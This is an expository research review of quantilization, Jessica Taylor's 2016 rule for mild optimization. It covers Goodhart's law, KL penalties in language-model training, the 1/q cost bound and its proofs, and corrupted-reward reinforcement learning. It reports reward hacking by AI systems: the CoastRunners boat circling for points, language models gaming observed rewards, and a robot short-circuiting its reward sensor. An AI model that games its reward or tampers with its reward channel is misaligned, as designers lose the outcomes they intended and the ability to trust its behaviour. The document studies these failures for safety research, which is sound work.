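# Quantilization in academic research since 2016, and its influence on practice

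## The problem of optimizing an imperfect goal too hard

Quantilization is a rule for choosing actions, meant for artificial agents whose stated goal only approximates what their designers want. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. The agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions, rather than taking the action with the highest score, because that action can be very bad. A well-known example from the same year involves a boat-racing game.

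### The boat that circled

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

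The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The points in this game were a *proxy reward*, a score that the system is given to optimize and that only approximates the *true reward*, which is what its designers want. The system cannot observe the true reward in full. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used the boat to illustrate this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their illustration, the two rewards agree on most routes through the game, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. They also pointed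 out that this is worse than ordinary noise, which a learner can average out with enough experience because a noisy score is right on average. The score in the lagoon is too high on every lap, so more experience only makes the learner more certain that circling is a good strategy.

The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned either. DeepMind (2020) explained that rewarding the boat for hitting things on the way changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. A stronger algorithm would have circled more efficiently. A few months before the boat example appeared, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had made the general point that a more capable learner is better at finding glitches, so improving it can make it less likely to win the game in the sense its programmers care about.

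Greater general knowledge and competence do not necessarily prevent a system from pursuing its stated reward at the expense of what its designers meant. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a set of small grid-world safety puzzles as text and gave them to language models, including some frontier models. Without any training on the tasks, the models collected high observed reward but did poorly on a safety objective hidden from them. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap, because the models settled into strategies that already earned reward before they had found safer ones. These toy worlds provide little evidence about how often deployed systems behave this way.

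### Goodhart's law, in its mild form

The general pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Quantilization needs only a weaker version of this claim, that a measure can be reliable over ordinary behaviour and fail under strong optimization. People often quote Goodhart as though every measure becomes worthless once anyone aims at it, which is too strong. If a measure were unreliable everywhere, there would be no point in optimizing it even gently.

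Taylor put the weaker version forward in January 2016, in *Another view of quantilizers*. In her example, ordinary factories that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners. But a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for its owner, since something has gone badly wrong for production to get that high.

She explains this with arithmetic. Suppose the proxy overstates the true value by no more than one point on average over some trusted range of behaviour. An action that turns up once in a thousand times within that range can still be overrated by as much as a thousand points, because it contributes only a thousandth of its error to the average. A system that searches for the highest proxy score will tend to find such actions, so the proxy's average accuracy gives no protection against them.

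*Embedded Agency* (2019) divides Goodhart's law more finely, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms, two of which matter here. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidates will on average be somewhat less good than their height suggests, and a statistician can correct for that. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation held. The boat is an example. Points and progress go together well enough among people trying to finish the race, but nobody had checked what happens in the lagoon. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as more frightening because a system's behaviour can change sharply, with little or no warning, as the system becomes more powerful.

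El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a *weak* law, under which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* law, under which it does harm. They proved that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large errors are. Long tails favour the strong law. Designers know least about the tail, because large errors are rare in the behaviour they have observed.

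### Measuring how far a system has moved

Comparing remedies for this problem requires three terms. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent might take in a given situation. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. In *imitation learning*, the agent studies demonstrations, usually by people, and adjusts its policy to act as the demonstrators did, which doesn't require a reward.

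The first remedy OpenAI suggested for the boat was imitation. The vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so an agent that copied them would try too. But an agent that only copies people has no reason to do better than they do. An obvious compromise is to start from human-like behaviour, push it some way towards higher reward, and track how far it has moved. The *base distribution* is the trusted distribution of actions that such a method starts from.

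There are two common ways to measure the distance. The *density ratio* of an action is how many times likelier the action is under the new policy than under the base distribution. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of that ratio. With π for the new policy, γ for the base distribution and *a* for an action:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(*a*) · ln[π(*a*) / γ(*a*)]

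With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that human players who reach the mouth of the lagoon stay on the course 99 times in 100 and turn in to circle once. An agent starts out copying them, and after a little training to score points, it circles 10 times in 100.

| Action | Base distribution | New policy | Density ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Contribution to KL |
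|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.095 | −0.086 |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.230 |

The last column multiplies each logarithm by the new policy's probability for that action. These products sum to a KL divergence of about 0.14 nats. If the agent circled every time, the density ratio of circling would be 100 and the divergence would be about 4.6 nats.

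These two measures can give different impressions of the same change. If each decision to circle does a fixed amount of damage, the new policy in the table does ten times as much damage on average as the human players did, which matches its density ratio of 10. Its KL divergence of 0.14 nats looks small because that average mostly reflects the nine times in ten that the agent stays on course. So a policy can have a low KL divergence even when it makes a rare, harmful action many times likelier. Quantilization caps the density ratio, while the best-known recipes for training language models penalize the KL divergence.

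### The same problem in language models

OpenAI also suggested using human feedback for the boat, and this became a standard way to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher.

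In the terms used above, the user's question is the situation, the answer is the action, and the language model as it stood before the final step is the base distribution. The reward model is a proxy reward learned from a limited number of comparisons, so it will overrate some kinds of answer. Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training against it is prone to over-optimization. *Reward overoptimization* here means the fall in true reward when a system pushes a proxy reward past some point. With human feedback, the designers no longer have to write the score by hand, but the system still optimizes a score that is only roughly right. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, a term subtracted from the reward that grows with the KL divergence from the base distribution. This penalty came into language-model training from 2017 onwards.

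### MIRI and mild optimization

MIRI approached the problem differently. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, MIRI's executive director describes a group that thinks about AI in the long term and wants people to know how to point advanced systems in useful directions by the time they exist. Around 2015 there were no such systems to experiment on, which shaped the work. The group's first agenda, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of late 2014, favoured problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would arise in almost any sufficiently advanced system, whatever its design. Much of the resulting research was mathematics about idealized agents.

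In July 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, closer to machine learning. It planned to spend about half its time on each, according to *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"* (2016). Taylor led the new work. MIRI's plans for 2016 and 2017 also listed stronger ties to the wider research community as a priority, though behind technical progress and expanding the team. Quantilization thus began at an institute somewhat apart from the academic field it hoped to influence.

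One of the eight topics on the new agenda was *mild optimization*, or how to build systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system told to make 1,000 paperclips and no more. Even with that limit, the system could spend every resource it has on making certain that there really are 1,000 paperclips and that its sensors have no faults. Penalizing side effects does not fully solve the problem either, because the system could use all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing what it does. The designers want a system that stops once it is reasonably confident it has made the paperclips.

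Engineers already had partial substitutes. They stopped training early to keep a model from fitting its data too closely, and they limited how far ahead a computer opponent searched so that people could enjoy playing against it. Many AI systems of the time were mild too, but only because they were weak, which would not help once systems became stronger. Taylor and colleagues could not simply penalize optimizing too hard, since it was not clear how to measure optimization. They suggested testing ideas by building Atari-like games with deliberate glitches and looking for methods that scored well without exploiting the glitches.

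The most familiar idea for restraint was *satisficing*, a term traced to Herbert Simon's work of 1956. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected result clears a threshold, rather than insisting on the best. This sounds like what people do when they settle for a good enough flat or job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested satisficing for AI systems in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

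A threshold rules out only bad scores, a weakness Bostrom himself had acknowledged. Taylor and colleagues imagined telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent probability of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and the system may adopt that plan because it clears the threshold.

A satisficer could also build a maximizer, a system that seeks the highest expected score it can get. Stuart Armstrong warned in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that this is a very effective way to satisfice, and MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* repeated the warning when introducing Taylor's paper. The satisficer would still be following its rule, but its designers would have to deal with the maximizer.

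Taylor and colleagues granted that satisficing would work fine if the system found the easy strategies before the extreme ones. A program choosing from a short list of familiar plans, for example, would not have the option of building a maximizer. But the satisficing rule doesn't guarantee a short list or a sensible order, and a more capable system will think of more plans. A better rule would have to consider both how well an action scores and how unusual it is, so that building a maximizer would count against a plan even if the plan would succeed.

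Taylor's quantilizer was one proposed rule of this kind, using the base distribution as the standard for what is usual. Language-model developers later adopted restraints that also tie a system to a trusted starting point. This report covers what academic researchers did with her proposal in the meantime and whether it influenced what the developers built.

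## 2015–2016: Taylor's definition, guarantee and stated limits

Taylor published much of the idea before her paper came out. The reference page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, lists two earlier notes of hers, dated 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016. The September note already contained the definition and the central proof. The paper, *Quantilizers* (2016), appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at that year's AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. In the abstract, which MIRI reprinted, Taylor imagines a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

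### The definition

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ over its possible actions, a proxy reward U (which Taylor calls a utility function), and a number q with 0 < q ≤ 1. When an action's results are uncertain, U is the action's expected score.

The agent ranks its actions from highest to lowest proxy reward and adds up their probabilities under the base distribution γ until the total reaches q. It then picks at random from the actions it has counted, in proportion to those probabilities.

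To write this exactly, let B(*a*) be the combined base probability of all actions ranked above *a*. A *q-quantilizer* takes action *a* with probability Q(*a*), where:

- Q(*a*) = γ(*a*)/q, if B(*a*) + γ(*a*) ≤ q
- Q(*a*) = 1 − B(*a*)/q, if B(*a*) < q < B(*a*) + γ(*a*)
- Q(*a*) = 0, if B(*a*) ≥ q

The middle line covers an action that straddles the cut-off, which gets whatever probability remains. When several actions tie, the order among them is arbitrary, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, noted when restating Taylor's results. Here is a small invented case with q = 0.1:

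| Plan | Proxy reward | Base probability | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A uses up half of the top tenth. Plan B is too big for the other half, so only part of it counts.

The fraction q refers to probability, not the number of plans, though phrases like "the top 10 percent of actions" can obscure this. Suppose people choose from a set of a million bizarre, high-scoring plans only once in a million decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer will choose from that set at most once in 100,000 decisions, however well the plans score.

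At q = 1 the agent samples from the whole base distribution γ. As q falls, it samples from a smaller top-scoring share of γ, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action in the *support* of γ, meaning the actions to which γ gives some probability. It never takes an action with a base probability of zero, whatever the value of q, and this is the only way a quantilizer with a tiny q still differs from an ordinary maximizer.

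MIRI suggested a distribution γ that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a person and a maximizer. For example, a system with the goal of curing cancer might discover that cancer rates fall if more people die of another illness first. People almost never try to bring this about, so γ gives such a plan very little probability, and a quantilizer would seldom adopt it even if a badly written goal scored it highly.

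MIRI made the same reply to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely delegate its task to a maximizer if doing so is rare under the base distribution γ. The argument would be much weaker if γ came from the behaviour of people who often build maximizers.

### Why expected cost rises by at most 1/q

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(*a*) that is never negative. In her September 2015 note, Taylor offered one way to define this cost, as how much worse the action is than doing nothing, judged by the designers' true values, or zero if it is no worse. Neither the agent nor the designers needs to know which actions are costly.

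The proof starts by showing that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was:

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/q for every action *a*

The two sides are equal for actions fully inside the top fraction, and the left side is zero for actions outside it. The straddling action and all the actions ranked above it have a combined base probability of at least q, so B(*a*) + γ(*a*) ≥ q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − B(*a*)/q ≤ γ(*a*)/q, as required.

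Now multiply both sides by the cost of each action and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(*a*) · c(*a*) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(*a*) · c(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected cost, on the left side, is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution γ, on the right. So a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

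The guarantee requires costs to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. It therefore does not limit the loss of benefits that the proxy reward fails to count. Carey later worked out what happens with other kinds of error.

The converse also holds. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, and only that action is costly, then the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the expected cost under γ. Keeping expected cost within that factor for *every* possible cost function is therefore equivalent to capping the density ratio at 1/q.

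### A thousand trading plans

Suppose γ gives equal probability to 1,000 plans for making money on the stock market. The plan with the lowest proxy reward scores 1 point, the next scores 2, and so on up to 1,000 for the best. The top plan crashes the market, which does 1,000 points of harm that the proxy reward doesn't count. The other 999 plans have no hidden harm.

| Rule | Plans it may choose | Average proxy reward | Expected cost | Proxy reward minus cost |
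|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base distribution, for an expected cost of 1. The maximizer always picks it, while the 0.1-quantilizer picks it once in 100 times, for an expected cost of 10, the most the bound allows.

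Most of the gain in proxy reward comes from moving from the base distribution to the top tenth, which adds 450 points of reward and 9 points of cost. Moving on to the top hundredth adds another 45 points of reward and 90 points of cost. With these numbers, the best choice is the top 45 plans (q = 0.045), which leaves about 956 points after subtracting costs.

The example makes quantilization look especially good because all the harm comes from the single top-scoring plan. If each of the top 100 plans instead had a cost of 10 and the rest had none, the expected cost would still be 1 for the base distribution and 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer. But the maximizer's cost would also be 10, so choosing at random from the top tenth would be no safer than taking the best plan. Quantilization protects against bad actions that are uncommon among the high-scoring ones. If nearly everything that scores well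 is harmful, the designers need a better proxy.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor's optimality theorem gives a reason to limit a maximizer by cutting off at a quantile rather than in some other way. If designers know only that the expected cost under the base distribution is at most some number *k*, no other rule gets a higher expected proxy reward for the same worst-case expected cost.

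The designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most *k* under γ, so for any policy, all of that cost could fall on the action with the highest density ratio. The policy's worst-case expected cost is therefore *k* times that ratio. To keep it at or below *k*/q, the designers have to keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

The remaining problem is to divide one unit of probability among the actions, with at most γ(*a*)/q for each action *a*. The average proxy reward is highest when the top-scoring action gets its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until none is left. This happens when the actions included have a combined base probability of q, and the resulting policy is the q-quantilizer.

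No other allocation under the same cap can have a higher average score. If an allocation gives some probability to one action while a higher-scoring action is still below its cap, moving a little probability to the higher-scoring action raises the average without breaking the cap. With the trading plans and a limit of 10, no plan may have a probability above 1 percent, so a policy scores highest by putting 1 percent on each of the top 100.

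The theorem concerns the worst case, and someone who knows more about where the cost lies can do better. A trader who rightly suspected the top plan could skip it and choose among the next 100, for an average proxy reward of 949.5 with no cost, compared with 940.5 after costs for the quantilizer. Without that suspicion, the cost might just as well lie on the second-best plan. Skipping the top plan would then lower the average proxy reward by one point and leave the worst-case cost at 10.

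Taylor's January 2016 note reworked the theorem to show how to choose q. It assumes that the designers know *k* and want to guarantee the highest possible true reward, which is the proxy reward minus the hidden cost. The best policy is again a q-quantilizer, with q chosen to maximize the average proxy reward minus *k*/q. If that maximum is negative, the agent should do nothing. In practice *k* is hard to know, because it depends on the rare, large errors that the designers were worried about.

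A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a short introduction for newcomers, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work and the general advice to stay close to a safe policy a lesser contribution, since the KL penalty serves the same purpose. This seems right, because many people have thought of moving only part of the way from imitation to optimization, but the theorem specifies one way to do it and states the assumption that justifies it.

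The assumption matters because a different measure of distance leads to a different rule. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. If the penalty depends on the logarithm of the largest density ratio, the best policy is a quantilizer. If it depends on the KL divergence, the best policy reweights every action smoothly, with no cut-off.

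### How much depends on the base distribution

The guarantee limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to γ's, so it can be no more reassuring than γ itself. If γ leads to a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer may cause one as often as once in a thousand. If γ leads to one once in a thousand decisions, the bound for the same quantilizer is a probability of 1, which any policy satisfies.

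The base distribution also has to include useful actions. Random motor commands sent to a robot would probably be quite safe, because they would seldom carry out a clever plan. But they would also almost never do anything useful, so an agent would need an extremely small q to accomplish anything, and the factor 1/q would be enormous. A base built from skilled human behaviour allows a larger q, but it includes more ways of doing harm competently.

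Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so Taylor suggested training a model on what people do and sampling from that. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that works through her paper, argues that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more capable. For instance, asking the model for an exceptionally capable biologist makes both useful research and engineered pandemics more likely.

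The guarantee requires only that the *expected* hidden cost under γ be low. A single action can have an arbitrarily high cost if it is rare enough under γ, so a comment under the post is too strict when it says that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper bound. Somebody must still justify the figure for the expected cost, which is difficult in practice because a few rare disasters can dominate it.

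### Repeated decisions

MIRI's announcement says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is because the factor 1/q applies to each decision, and the factors multiply. An agent that makes five independent choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of choices 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

For example, suppose an agent has ten equally likely options at each of five steps and always takes the highest-scoring one. Each step stays within the limit of 10, but the agent is certain to follow a path that has a 1 in 100,000 chance under γ. If the harm comes only from completing that path, the expected harm is 100,000 times higher than under γ.

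Taylor's September note gives an example with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points, and the base distribution is uniform. A 1/8-quantilizer that treats the games separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 each time. The base distribution would produce two such numbers with probability 1/64, so a harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high becomes 64 times as likely.

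The player could instead quantilize once, over *pairs* of numbers. The top eighth of all pairs consists of those that add up to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times likelier. The average score falls from 1.875 points to about 1.67. If the player accepts a factor of 64, quantilizing over pairs at q = 1/64 gives about 1.88 points, slightly more than treating the games separately. This follows from the optimality theorem, which says that for any given factor, it is best to quantilize the whole plan at once.

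Quantilizing a whole plan is hard when the agent must act for a long time in a world it cannot predict. The agent can instead quantilize each choice separately, but more mildly. To keep the overall factor down to 10 across five choices, each choice needs a q of about 0.63, which rules out only the worst 37 percent of options. Across 1,000 choices, each needs a q of about 0.998, which rules out only the worst 0.2 percent. The agent is then close to an imitator in each choice, though the small improvements may add up.

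The bound is much better if the harms from separate decisions add up and none depends on the other decisions. The expected harm from each decision then grows by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the total. Much of ordinary life seems to be roughly like this.

Taylor warned against assuming it, however. She imagined a program that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with a coin flip as the base distribution. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the orders encoded a dangerous AI, all of the damage would come from their pattern. Each order would look harmless on its own, since none is more than twice as likely as it was under the coin flip.

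Taylor did not think independent quantilizers would do this, and her intuition was that quantilizing decisions separately is usually not dangerous. She wanted a condition on costs that would permit separate quantilizing but still forbid the program hidden in the orders, and left finding one as an open question.

### Ordinary actions with extreme consequences

The remaining limit concerns base distributions in which everyday actions turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Taylor had butterfly effects in mind. For example, leaving the house a minute later changes whom you meet, which might eventually change history for better or worse. People ignore such effects because they can't tell whether they will be good or bad, and the two possibilities roughly cancel.

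Taylor's guarantee counts costs but not benefits, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If each ordinary action is equally likely to be worth a million points more or a million points less than it appears, the average error is zero, but the average cost is 500,000 points. A 0.1-quantilizer's bound is ten times that, or 5 million, which is useless here because no action has a cost above a million.

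Whether the agent then does any harm depends on the proxy reward. If the reward is unrelated to the distant consequences, the top tenth of actions will contain about as many with good consequences as bad, and the two will still roughly balance. If high rewards correlate with bad consequences, the agent will favor the harmful actions and leave out the beneficial ones that had offset them. Taylor raised the problem because a very capable system might be able to predict consequences that people cannot.

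### Targeted impact

A quantilizer that stays close to ordinary behaviour everywhere will not achieve much out of the ordinary. Taylor's paper therefore includes a variant for *targeted impact*. As MIRI described it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer should have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. The variant is meant to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in costs.

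*Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses confusion about where the improvement in this part of Taylor's argument comes from. According to the post, the argument ends with the same condition as the ordinary case, and so apparently with the same algorithm.

The guarantee can be read as covering only some kinds of harm, because its proof works for any non-negative cost. The designers of a system that designs engines, for example, might count damage outside the workshop and ignore how strange the engine is. If random designs from γ rarely hurt anyone outside, the quantilizer's designs will do so at most 1/q times as often, even if the engine is unlike anything anyone has seen. On this reading the agent chooses exactly as before, but the designers have less to prove about γ. They must still choose a q small enough to find a remarkable engine, and a smaller q weakens the guarantee by raising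 the factor 1/q.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

One critic in the forum discussion argued that quantilization adds nothing to the much older idea of restricting how much a system can output. The critic measured selection in bits. Picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Choosing from the top 1/1,024 of a distribution is about as selective, so a q-quantilizer has roughly log₂(1/q) bits of choice, which is about 10 bits for q = 0.001 and about 20 for q = 0.000001.

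The critic then argued that a q-quantilizer and a perfect optimizer limited to that many bits of output do about equally well at any goal, apart from a constant number of extra bits. Suppose q is 1/1,024. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by using a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 will be in the top 1/1,024, so one should appear fairly early, and the optimizer can specify that strategy's position in little more than 10 bits.

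Conversely, suppose the strategy an optimizer would choose is a computer program 10 bits long. If the base distribution favours short programs, that program has a base probability of about 1/1,024, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability will do at least as well as the program. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and had found this unsatisfactory, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure.

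The arithmetic is sound, but the second half of the argument needs a base distribution in which anything with a short description is reasonably likely. "Build a maximizer" may have a short description, and under such a distribution a quantilizer with 20 bits of choice could well select it. Under a distribution of human behaviour, the same plan might have a probability of one in a trillion. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million, which also has 20 bits of choice, would then carry it out at most once in a million decisions.

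So the safety has to come from the base distribution, which counting bits doesn't account for. A reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes nearly the same point. According to the commenter, a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't sample from a trusted model at all, in cases where the base is safe and success takes little filtering. The commenter worried less about the statistical trade-off than about the base being unsafe.

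The objection still limits what one can expect from a quantilizer. It can easily find a useful plan that turns up once in a thousand draws from γ. But if the plan is as rare under γ as a catastrophe, any q small enough to find the plan is also small enough to find the catastrophe, and the bound offers no protection.

### Running one

In principle, an agent can quantilize by drawing many plans from γ, scoring them, and choosing at random from the top fraction q. Finding one plan in that fraction takes about 1/q draws on average, so ten bits of selection (q ≈ 1/1,000) takes about a thousand draws, and twenty bits takes about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this is a lot of computation for a small gain, and that it would probably be better used to train a larger model for longer.

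For a very small q, the agent would have to search for good plans instead of sampling from γ until it found one. Ordinary search does not account for how likely a plan was under γ, so it loses the guarantee. One possibility raised in the discussion under Taylor's 2015 note was to train the agent against an opponent that bets on whether an action came from the agent or from γ. An agent that overused some unusual action would then lose its bets. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, still described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem, and LessWrong calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

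## 2017: quantilization against corrupted rewards

The year after Taylor's paper, five researchers applied quantilization to reinforcement learning. They were Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, and Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind. A short version of their paper appeared at IJCAI 2017, a large general AI conference, and a longer version contains the proofs and more experiments. Everitt and colleagues thanked Taylor for her comments on quantilization.

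"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" examines what an agent can do when some of the rewards it sees are false and it can't tell which. Quantilization is one of the paper's two remedies, and it has the weaker guarantees.

### A model of false rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The world consists of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action, and each state gives the agent a reward.

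In a *corrupt reward MDP*, every state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(*s*) = C*ₛ*(true reward(*s*))

In most states C changes nothing. In a corrupt state it does, and the agent gets the same false number on every visit.

The model represents errors as states whose observed reward differs from the true one, regardless of cause. The boat's designers chose a bad score. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. A more intelligent agent might hijack the reward channel deliberately.

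Everitt and colleagues measured performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy that knows which world it is in. Regret per step ranges from 0 for an agent that matches that policy to 1 for an agent that gets no reward when it could have had the maximum at every step. Since the agent doesn't know its world in advance, they looked at its highest regret across the worlds it might face.

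### Why a cleverer learner still fails

If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent has a good strategy. The proof of this *no-free-lunch theorem* pairs each world with another in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, but the corruption is adjusted so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so an agent that averages 0.7 in one averages 0.3 in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

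The house robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell from its experience whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for cakes.

Everitt and colleagues sum up the theorem by saying that no agent can outperform a random one. This claim is stronger than the theorem's factor of two, but it is true in worlds where the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Suppose all the observed rewards are equal. Any agent spends at most an equal share of its time in some state, and in the worst case that state is the only one with any true reward. An agent that divides its time equally among the states does at least this well in every such world.

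They therefore assumed that at most *m* states are corrupt. Designers may also know that certain states are safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent. In all of the paper's examples, including the boat's lagoon, some observed rewards are far from the true ones, which rules out the perhaps more natural assumption that the two are always close.

They then made the problem even easier by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. They also assumed that, for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states are then worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more. They acknowledged that an agent can rarely stay where it likes outside toy problems.

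Even in these easy worlds, two Bayesian agents can fail almost completely. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities as it learns. One agent maximizes expected observed reward, so its failure is unsurprising. The other maximizes expected *true* reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it, so it would avoid a high-scoring state that it had reason to think corrupt.

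Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring them all, the agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But it would observe the same rewards if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 had a true reward of 1. In that case, only two states are corrupt and good states are as plentiful as before, but the agent loses 0.9 per step forever and, as in the lagoon, more experience doesn't help.

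As the number of states grows, the average regret of both agents approaches 1. The proof requires only that the agent end up preferring one state to all the others, which happens under almost any starting beliefs.

This result is about the worst case. An agent that maximizes expected true reward does at least as well on average, judged by its own beliefs, as any other agent, including a quantilizer. Quantilization helps designers who don't trust those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues concede that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were distributed at random. They consider the worst case because, in their examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers.

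### Two remedies

Better feedback is the remedy with the stronger results. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't use observations from other states to correct a false reward. In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The agent can learn every true reward if it can check each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*m* different states. In the second case, at most *m* of the reports are false, so the majority is always right. Under either condition, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues thought that careful human evaluations, or stories that convey human values, could realistically provide such feedback. Watching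 a person act might not, because someone's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

Quantilization is for cases where such feedback is unavailable, since an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is often much easier to build. The quantilizing agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks, with equal probability, one of the states where it observed a reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

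The threshold δ serves the same purpose as Taylor's fraction q. If a tenth of the states reach the threshold, the agent is a 0.1-quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over states.

### Deriving the bound

Write |S| for the number of states and |S_δ| for the number that reach the threshold. At most *m* of the states on the list are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least:

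δ · (1 − *m*/|S_δ|)

No policy can get more than 1 per step, so the average regret is at most:

1 − δ · (1 − *m*/|S_δ|)

Good states are plentiful by assumption, which means that at least (1 − δ)|S| states reach the threshold. (Corruption might hide a few good states by lowering their scores, but this doesn't break the final bound.) Substituting that number gives:

average regret ≤ 1 − δ · (1 − *m*/((1 − δ)|S|))

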